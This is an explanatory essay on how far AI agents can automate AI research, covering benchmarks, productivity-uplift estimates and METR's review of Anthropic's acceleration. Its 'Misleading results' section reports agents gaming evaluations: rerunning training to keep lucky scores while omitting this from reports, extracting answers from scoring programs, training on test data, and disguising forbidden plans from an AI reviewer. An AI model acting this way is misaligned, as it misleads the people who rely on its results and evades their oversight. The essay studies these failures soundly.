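Inside the leading companies, people choose the tasks agents work on and often step in when the agents get stuck, so the companies' figures can't show how far agents would get alone. Controlled experiments can show this, because researchers give the agents a problem, computers and a budget, then leave them to work and judge what they produce. In some of these experiments, agents far outperformed skilled people, and in others they wrote papers that expert reviewers rejected. Agents generally do worse when the experimenter tells them less about what counts as success.

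### Fixed targets

Anthropic's speed test has a clear measure of success, since it times how much faster Claude can make code that trains a small model. *Automating AI Research*, by Anthropic co-founder Clark, lists the average speedups: 2.9 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 16.5 for Opus 4.5 that November, 30 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 52 for Claude Mythos Preview in April. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speedup. If the original program took an hour to run, the person's version would take 15 minutes and Mythos Preview's 69 seconds.

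Anthropic warns against reading this as a speedup of real training, because the number depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste from the code that trains Claude. The human figure also covers only eight hours of work, and a person with a week might get well past 4.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve worked on code that Google uses. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores any version. AlphaEvolve shows some of the best versions so far to a language model, which proposes edits. AlphaEvolve then runs the edited program and records its score. Versions that score well join the pool of examples for the next round.

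In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. So the routine must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. A 1% saving is worth a lot of money on a training run as large as Gemini's, but Google would have trained the models without it.

Agents have also become very good at rerunning other people's research. The benchmark CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code. According to Clark, the best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.

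*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a research engineer's whole job. Each agent got a small model that had only been pre-trained, one test on which to improve the model's score, and ten hours on a single H100 GPU. The agent could use the web but got no starter code or data, so it had to find the data, choose a training method and write all the code itself.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to solve small programming problems, starting from a score of zero. The first attempt, on 203,000 examples, ran out of time after nearly six hours, so Claude cut the number to 20,000. The resulting model solved 28.7% of the problems, and a last attempt with 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. Model usage for the whole job cost $4.62.

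Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average of any agent, 23.2% across four base models and seven tests. The untrained models scored 7.5%, and the versions that their own developers had post-trained scored 51.1%, so Opus 4.6 closed about 36% of the gap. That figure may overstate its progress, because the untrained models scored 18.1% when their prompts included a few worked examples. The agents may have spent much of their effort teaching the models how to format an answer.

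Newer agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports a separate score for each base model, which makes its results hard to compare with the earlier average. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B scored 4.5% before the agents trained it, and Alibaba's official version scored 44.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the base model's score to 36.5%, closing nearly 80% of the gap.

| Test | After training by GPT-5.6 Sol | Official version |
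|---|---|---|
| Function calling (using software tools) | 93.5% | 84.0% |
| School mathematics | 75.0% | 82.2% |
| Programming | 56.1% | 70.1% |
| Graduate-level science | 30.5% | 33.3% |
| Health advice | 27.5% | 29.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 15.0% | 26.7% |
| Creative writing | 13.6% | 49.2% |

Sol had an advantage in the table's comparison because it could train a separate model for each test, whereas Alibaba's single model has to handle all seven and everything else its users ask for. But Sol had only ten GPU-hours per test, while official post-training typically takes thousands.

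Several groups are now building systems to raise these scores. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes some of these systems, including AutoTrainess, which divides the job into explicit steps such as planning, data preparation and evaluation. A high score from such a system partly reflects the work of the people who devised the steps.

### People set the question, agents find the method

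Anthropic's project on weak-to-strong supervision, where a weaker model supervises a stronger one, gave agents more freedom. It was a small-scale stand-in for people supervising an AI system smarter than themselves. In the main test of Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a teacher model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled which of two chat replies was better, and made many mistakes. A student with 4 billion parameters had to learn from those labels. Its score was

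$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels}-\text{teacher}}$$

where each term is accuracy on test examples. A student no better than its teacher gets 0, and one that does as well as if the labels had all been correct gets 1.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing code and results, and scored 0.97. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work. Some of the agents' methods were simple. One that scored 0.68 trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them with smaller adjustments.

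The comparison favours the agents in some ways. They worked for 800 hours in total, about seven times as long as two people working eight-hour days for a week. They could submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked, so in effect they tuned their methods on the test. People had also given each agent a different direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents converged on a few ideas and scored lower.

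The best method also worked when Wen and colleagues tried it on mathematics and programming data, which is good evidence that it was not specific to one dataset. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on programming. The researchers also took a method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they applied the method badly. They report no such trial of the method that scored 0.97, so its value at that scale is unknown.

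*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on ten problems instead of one. Each problem was a kind of bad behaviour in a small open model, such as deceiving users, agreeing with their mistakes or obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the earlier results, propose a training method, and write it up before seeing how well it worked, so that it couldn't revise the write-up to fit the result. Another Claude model checked the code for rule-breaking. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one GPU, and a separate program scored it.

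Each problem had between three and five benchmarks. If c is the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that a method closes on one benchmark, the overall score is the geometric mean:

$$\left(c_1\times c_2\times\dots\times c_n\right)^{1/n}$$

The agents were scored on the geometric mean of the share of the gap they closed on each benchmark, so they had to improve results on all of them. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. The evaluator also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

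The best methods' scores ranged from 26% on the problem of models agreeing with users' mistakes to 96% on the problem of models exploiting flaws in a stated goal. On all ten problems, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method for one of seven problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The conditions favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per problem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

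Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 that didn't, so for these problems, at least, the agents didn't need an expert to tell them where to begin. They still needed the literature and drew heavily on it. For example, 98% of their methods for reducing agreement with users' mistakes followed one published approach.

Claude Sonnet 5 then worked on an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, using only 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is more encouraging for production use than the half-point gain on Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit used to measure its results, and the early version had already received some safety training. Anthropic's full process must also handle far more than ten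 behaviours.

### Original research

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether agents can invent a method as good as one people recently invented. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a form of post-training in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper, and each got 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

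On a generous reading, Sol's method gained 35% as much as SDPO. But Sol's method also slowed training, so it had more hours to improve. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time, the gain fell to 15% of SDPO's, and even that seems to have come from older methods that Sol already knew. Fable 5's method gained nothing.

However, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If Epoch AI tested the restricted version, Fable 5's failure is weak evidence of what Anthropic's best model can do.

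Finding the right idea was only part of the difficulty. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, but the model still fell short of the published result. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, fell short too, although the paper was probably in their training data. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 gave up trying to rebuild it after several bad results.

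Kirgis and colleagues used reviews by researchers instead of an automatic score. They gave agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet published, and members of the original research teams reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model built for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for GPUs.

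The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but were impressed by some of the work. The agents had read widely and run hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own early ideas. Apart from one bug in the agent software, the agents solved every technical problem themselves, including repeated crashes of four rented GPU servers. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't recover from.

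The agents misjudged what their results meant. The one working on tables discarded six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after weak tests on data it had altered. It then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their own AI reviewer had never accepted a draft.

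To check whether the model or its software had caused the earlier mistakes, Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software. Sol improved on the earlier attempt by finding some realistic data, but otherwise made most of the same mistakes. It also spent the whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the submissions, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents also had to hand in a paper even if they had found nothing, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they have publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They have released the reviews so that others can judge.

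The original AI Scientist, a 2024 agent system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, started from code that people had written. AI Scientist-v2 worked without such templates, and in 2025 Sakana submitted three of the system's papers for blind review at a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The same year, the ACL conference accepted a paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology, into its main proceedings, although people had helped to prepare the manuscript and respond to reviewers.

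Acceptance is weak evidence of research ability. Sakana's staff had picked the three papers from a larger batch, and workshops generally accept a bigger share of submissions than main conferences do. Reviewing is also very noisy. Kirgis and colleagues recount how the conference NeurIPS twice gave the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If three weak papers each have a 30% chance of getting in, the chance that at least one succeeds is

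$$1-0.7^3\approx 66\%$$

### Misleading results

Both agents in InnovationEval, Fable 5 and Sol, made their methods look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs many times and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 wrote in its transcript that it was doing the reruns "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own.

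Because training involves chance, reporting only the best of many runs can make a useless method look like progress. Suppose the method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, and the best of 150 about 2.6 points above.

The reports also presented old ideas as new. Astra never mentioned SDPO, although it had searched for the name in the code it was given. Owen and Bye aren't sure how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion, but the transcripts show that Sol and Fable 5 recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores.

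Chen and colleagues caught agents using the same trick. A monitor checked the records of all 1,601 methods and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, agents repeated runs to get a lucky score. In eight, they disguised a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer that had to approve it. The study reported none of the 39 methods. The monitor also ran on Claude, so the true rate of cheating may well be higher.

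In the weak-to-strong experiment, some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring program. They changed their answer to only one test example, and if the score went up, they knew the new answer was right. A cap on submissions stopped this only when it allowed as few as about ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work. In PostTrainBench, some agents trained on the test questions or handed in a model that its developer had already post-trained. Rank and colleagues used an AI judge to look for both kinds of cheating and assigned the untrained model's score to any run it caught.

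Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind. Their agents dropped attractive initial claims when the evidence contradicted them. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. The agents probably had less to gain from luck, because no automatic score rewarded lucky runs. The experiments therefore don't establish a general rate of dishonesty, but they do show that someone has to check how an agent got a good score before believing it. This checking uses up some of the time the agent saved.

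### Why agents do worse without a clear target

A reliable score lets an agent succeed with mediocre judgment, as long as attempts are cheap. Suppose only 2% of an agent's ideas are any good, and the score always identifies those. The chance of finding at least one good idea in n attempts is

$$1-0.98^n$$

which is 18% for 10 attempts and 95% for 150. The score does the work of Ashby's sieve. An agent without one may have the good idea and throw it away, as may have happened to the agents that gave up on their early hypotheses after weak tests.

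The agents in InnovationEval had a score and still failed, which shows that a score isn't enough. They probably failed partly because each attempt needed so much compute. An attempt in the August study took about half a GPU-hour, but if properly testing a new post-training method takes 100, a budget of 3,000 GPU-hours allows only 30 attempts. The agents also had to improve on a strong method from which people had already taken the easy gains, whereas the code in Anthropic's speed test left plenty of room for improvement.

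The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study got written feedback from AI reviewers, which raised most of the objections that human reviewers raised later. But the AI reviewers also made many minor complaints, and the agents gave everything similar weight. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed better data or a fresh start. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call this a lack of creativity, poor judgment or an inability to let go of a first interpretation. Training may be partly responsible. Developers can train agents on large numbers of tasks that a program scores, so agents have probably had much more practice at raising a score than at deciding when to abandon a project.

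But as the target changes between these experiments, the human standard also rises, and the models and budgets differ. The speed test compares Claude with a person who has four to eight hours, and the August study compares agents with ideas that nobody was allowed to refine. Both InnovationEval and Kirgis and colleagues compare agents with finished research papers, which exist because the work went well. Many human researchers would also fail to match SDPO with 3,000 GPU-hours, and the agents' 15% would be easier to interpret if someone had measured how many. A cleaner experiment would give the same agents the same question twice, once with a score and once without.

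The results also go out of date quickly. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Repeating the test on the newest models wouldn't settle whether they can invent a method like SDPO, because their training data probably includes it. Testing each generation of models requires a new paper that isn't in their training data, and Kirgis and colleagues' design also requires experts willing to spend days reviewing what the agents write.

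## How much more productive does AI make AI researchers?

An AI agent that can't complete a research project alone can still save its supervisor a lot of time. No leading AI company is known to have measured how much more productive AI makes its researchers by having some of them work without it for a few months, which would be expensive and very unpopular. The available estimates are therefore indirect, and they range from slightly below 1x (a small slowdown) to 4x or more.

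The amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merge each day has risen eightfold. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Coding is only part of research, and a line of code may be worth less than it used to be.

### The limit on speeding up one part of a job

Suppose a researcher's project takes ten weeks. She spends five of them writing code and the other five reading, planning experiments and working out what the results mean. AI then makes her coding eight times as fast but doesn't help with anything else. The coding now takes 5/8 of a week, so the whole project takes about 5.6 weeks. If coding made up a share p of the original work and becomes s times as fast, the speedup of the whole is

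$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+\dfrac{p}{s}}$$

With p = 0.5 and s = 8, this gives

$$\frac{1}{0.5+0.5/8}\approx 1.8$$

If a researcher spends half of a ten-week project coding, she would still need five weeks for the rest even if agents wrote the code instantly, so she could finish at most twice as fast. In general, if coding takes up a fraction p of her time, the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p). For instant coding to make her eight times as fast, coding would have to take up 87.5% of her time.

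Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Her other work used to take half of the time on each project and now takes 89%, so making her coding 16 times as fast instead of eight would save her only another day and a half. OpenAI similarly expects that tasks that are hard to automate could hold research back as they take up more of researchers' time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). At Anthropic, people working with strong models have come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

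### What an eightfold rise in code implies

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of code. If that were true at Anthropic, its staff could produce more code only by finishing more projects, and their total code output would at most double. It rose eightfold, so they must be writing several times as much code per project.

Much of the new code may be unnecessary, but researchers may also be using code in place of other work. For example, a researcher who used to spend a day deciding which of five experiments to run might now have an agent write the code for all five.

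In July 2026, Kwa worked out how large the uplift would be if the new code were as good as the old and researchers divided their time sensibly. He started with the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard way for economists to relate output to two inputs:

$$Y=C^{\beta}N^{1-\beta}$$

Here Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of time that went into coding before AI. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of what people tell him is reasonable. If code increases by a factor M and nothing else changes, the uplift U is

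$$U=M^{\beta}=8^{0.5}\approx 2.83$$

Each doubling of the code multiplies research output by about 1.41, and an eightfold rise is three doublings.

Cobb–Douglas assumes that code can replace other work to a particular degree, which economists measure with σ, the elasticity of substitution. σ is zero for left and right shoes, since a second left shoe is useless without another right one, and large for butter and margarine. Cobb–Douglas has σ = 1. Kwa repeated the calculation for other values of σ, each time finding how much faster coding must have become to produce eight times the code.

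| σ | Speedup of coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift is nearly the same at σ = 0.5 and σ = 3, although researchers would divide their time very differently. At σ = 0.5, they soon run short of uses for more code, so they would have written this much only if AI had made coding 23 times as fast. They would now spend about a sixth of their time coding and gain mostly from having more time for other work. At σ = 3, they would code almost all the time. Their coding hours would have nearly doubled, so they could have written this much if AI had made coding only 4.2 times as fast.

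This stability is partly luck. For values of σ near 1, the estimate changes by approximately

$$\Delta\ln U\approx\beta(1-\beta)\left[\frac{(\ln M)^2}{2}-\ln M\right](\sigma-1)$$

and the part in square brackets happens to be zero when M = e² ≈ 7.4, very close to 8. If the code had increased thirtyfold, raising σ from 1 to 1.5 would have moved the estimate from about 5.5 to 7.0. The method will therefore become less reliable if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

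The calculation also provides evidence about σ. Amdahl's law corresponds to σ = 0, where an eightfold rise is impossible. At σ = 0.3, an eightfold rise would require coding to be 114 times as fast and take up only 3.5% of researchers' time, which Kwa finds implausible. He concludes that σ is at least 0.5. If he is right, code can replace a fair amount of other research work, and the estimate of 1.8 from Amdahl's law is too low.

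But someone confident that code can't replace much other work could instead conclude that a lot of the new code is useless. The line count can't settle this. Anthropic could help by publishing what share of their time its researchers now spend coding, since the values of σ in the table imply anything from 3.5% to 95%.

Kwa also tried a model in which AI helps less with important code, such as the code for a large experiment, than with minor scripts. If half of coding time used to go into minor code, an eightfold rise would mean that people were writing minor code about 23 times as fast with AI, but important code only 2.8 times as fast. The uplift would be 2.49. Other plausible divisions of coding time gave uplifts between 2.33 and 2.66.

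Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. The uplift would be higher if AI also helped with other work. For instance, if AI made everything besides coding 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb–Douglas figure would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. He notes that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

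Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. Kwa thinks this is compatible with his estimate, because progress also depends on computing power. He uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speedup in overall progress is the labour uplift raised to the power 0.55. Under this rule, an uplift of 2.83 makes progress only 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

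### Is the new code as good as the old?

These estimates treat a line of code from 2026 as equal to one from 2024, but AI models tend to write more lines for the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote about 1.83 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI, though the true ratio could easily be anywhere from 1.22 to 2.57. If Anthropic's new code is padded by the same factor of 1.83, the eightfold rise is really about 4.4-fold. Kwa's model that distinguishes minor from important code then gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

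Kwa doubts that padding explains much more than this. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it. It then rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. The newer models didn't seem much wordier than earlier ones, so padding is unlikely to explain most of the later rise. But he admits that researchers who no longer have time to read their code may let it become bloated.

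His colleague Nate Rush thinks an uplift of 2 is plausible but that Kwa puts too much weight on one measure. Rush supposes that AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it has very little value. Eight times as much code would then contain only roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, and with β = 0.5 the uplift would be about 1.6. Neither assumption is extreme, so the case for an uplift above 2 is fairly fragile.

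Some of the code written with AI is certainly low-value. Kwa says that people at METR now build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, or redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. But this code still has some value. If a tool would take 25 hours by hand and takes one hour with AI, a sensible researcher builds it only if it is worth at least an hour of her ordinary work. Each hour of hand-coding it replaces is then worth at least a twenty-fifth of a normal hour.

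People may not be so sensible. Writing code with an agent can be more fun than thinking about a confusing result, and a company that publishes how many lines of code its staff produce may encourage them to produce more, even if, as Anthropic says, it doesn't reward them for it.

The average could also hide large differences between people. Anthropic describes the eightfold rise as the output of the typical engineer, but Kwa points out that it is total code divided by the number of contributors. A small group running many agents could raise that average a lot while the median engineer's output rose far less than eightfold. The contributors also include anyone who wrote code in the past year, whether or not they do research. Much of Anthropic's code goes into products, and writing product code faster doesn't directly improve its models.

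OpenAI has seen a similar rise. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that OpenAI ships several times as much code per contributor as it did before 2025, but that the company warns against treating line counts as research progress.

Some evidence from outside the AI companies suggests that much of the extra code doesn't lead to more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* If the two increases correspond, 2.8 times the activity produced 1.3 times the releases, which implies β ≈ 0.25 in Kwa's formula. Eight times the code would then give an uplift of about 1.7. This comparison is rough because 180% is the top of a range,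 a release isn't a unit of research, and new releases may contain more than earlier ones.

### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems by timing the work itself. METR has run two with experienced developers of open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one, and the developers recorded how long each task took.

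In the first trial, from February to June 2025, AI made the developers slower. METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 others worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Second trial, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
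| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so on these figures alone AI might have had no effect. METR thinks the real effect was larger, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they chose. More developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged people from joining.

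Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Holding back such tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two more that each take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI cuts her total from 80 hours to 44. If she holds back the two long tasks, AI will appear to make no difference in the trial.

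Some developers also failed to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. For others, the quality of their work differed depending on whether they had AI, and completion time alone doesn't measure that difference.

Agents make it hard to measure how long a task took. If an agent works for three hours while the developer does something else, and she spends 20 minutes giving instructions and checking the result, the task could count as 20 minutes or as more than three hours. This problem would be worse at OpenAI, where most researchers run several agents at once.

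METR considers the second trial very weak evidence about the size of the speedup, and thinks the trial's estimate is probably a lower bound. It may try shorter trials with higher pay, or assign everyone the same tasks. It has also considered having each developer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers could then not hold back particular tasks, but it would be even harder to recruit people willing to work without AI for a whole trial.

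Neither trial measured AI researchers, and the second started with 2025 tools, so they don't refute Kwa's estimate for mid-2026. Both also timed tasks that developers had already planned. If AI mainly helps by letting people take on different work, such as running five experiments instead of choosing one, trials like these would leave out most of that benefit.

### Researchers' own estimates

The first trial also showed that people can be badly wrong about their own uplift. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them slower, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.4.

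In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI model. The question covered only projects they would have worked on even without AI, so it excluded tools that nobody would have built by hand. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and because METR found that developers overestimated how much AI sped them up.

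There is no particular reason to think that Anthropic's researchers make the same error as open-source developers did a year earlier, so dividing the poll's figure of 4 by 1.4, which gives about 2.8, may not be the right correction. A better check is to compare the poll with code from the same period. Anthropic's code output per person in the first quarter of 2026 was 5.8 times its old level, so the Cobb–Douglas formula gives an uplift of about 2.4. For the uplift to reach 4, AI would also have had to make everything besides coding about 2.8 times as fast. That seems like a lot for planning experiments and interpreting results, where agents are weakest.

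METR's own survey of 349 technical workers found a lower average self-reported uplift, which Kwa puts at around 2. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because METR surveyed many kinds of engineers and researchers, most of whom presumably had no access to Anthropic's best model. Self-reported uplift has also kept rising, and METR's October assessment of Anthropic includes some reports of 12.

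The design of a staff survey can matter as much as who answers it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to support its claim that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR reviewed the report and thought the survey provided little evidence. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse choice of answers, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the report's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence such as its own tests of the model.

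For Anthropic's researchers in spring 2026, an uplift of around 2 seems the most reasonable guess, and anything from 1.5 to 3 is easy to defend. Applying Rush's discounts gives the bottom of that range. The top is right only if most of the new code is useful or AI helps noticeably with work other than coding. The models have improved since then, so the uplift is probably higher now.

### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

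OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement compares AI to a very good mid-career research engineer working as an assistant, and doesn't give a productivity multiple. The next threshold in the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, "Critical", requires a model that can do all of AI research, or one that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

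An assistant engineer would presumably less than double a researcher's output, because two equally productive people can do at most about twice the work of one, and the researcher has to spend some time explaining what she wants. The High threshold therefore implies a productivity gain roughly in line with the estimates for Anthropic.

OpenAI said that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached High. GPT-6.2 Astra later did, but OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which thezvi quotes, puts GPT-6.2 Sol below the threshold. OpenAI based the ratings on five kinds of test:

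| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why real OpenAI experiments failed, from their code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program that runs a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip |
| NanoGPT | Cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model on one task within a fixed budget |
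| MLE-Bench Revised | Build a model that makes good predictions from competition data |

Research engineers work on problems like these, and the debugging test is especially close to daily work at OpenAI. But the threshold concerns how much a model helps researchers, whereas the tests measure what it can do alone. A model could get top marks and still save a researcher little time if she had to check everything it did. Another could fail the tests but help her a great deal by answering small questions all day. thezvi thinks there are too few tests to give a good picture on their own, but that they are good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside the company.

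The internal poll that Infobae reports, in which 27 of 28 researchers chose the newest model over the engineer, addresses the comparison in the threshold more directly. But the poll recorded only which option they preferred, so the result would have been the same whether the model was slightly better than the engineer or ten times better. The researchers may also have valued things besides output, such as the model being available at any hour, working on 16 jobs at once, and needing no career management. The 28 researchers are a small part of OpenAI's research staff, and they were comparing their own employer's product with an imagined engineer.

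## Is AI progress speeding up because of AI?

An AI company's models don't necessarily improve faster when its researchers get more done. In autumn 2026, METR examined whether Anthropic's do. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been until October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. There is reasonably good public evidence for some acceleration, but much less about the cause.

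### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to the blogger Zvi, who quotes its report at length, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on agents. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), so it relied largely on data that Anthropic had collected.

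METR wrote a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence. METR says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to trust METR's judgment more than is ideal.

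Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, though he accepted that leaving them out makes METR's work harder to check. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace. McCandlish's argument is a good reason to hide the techniques that sped up training, but a weaker reason to hide how much each cause contributed.

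### Two slopes

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. METR plotted the models' scores against time and estimated that they rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, estimates the recent slope on METR's graph at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15. If the earlier slope were exactly 15, the interval would allow a recent slope from 23 to 42. The interval is wide partly because METR had only a year of data after October 2025, and a company finishes a limited number of models in a year.

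Lorica reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, a variation that the confidence interval from any one analysis doesn't capture. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic has accelerated by a factor of about 2 on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Most, but not all, of the project's staff share this view. METR had thought any substantial acceleration would be surprising, because research gives diminishing returns and progress depends so much on growth in computing power.

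A single jump in scores can also look like an acceleration. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year throughout, but halfway through the last year the company switches to a much larger kind of model that scores five points higher. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year would have a slope of about 22.5 points a year, so the measured acceleration would be 1.5 times even though the underlying rate never changed.

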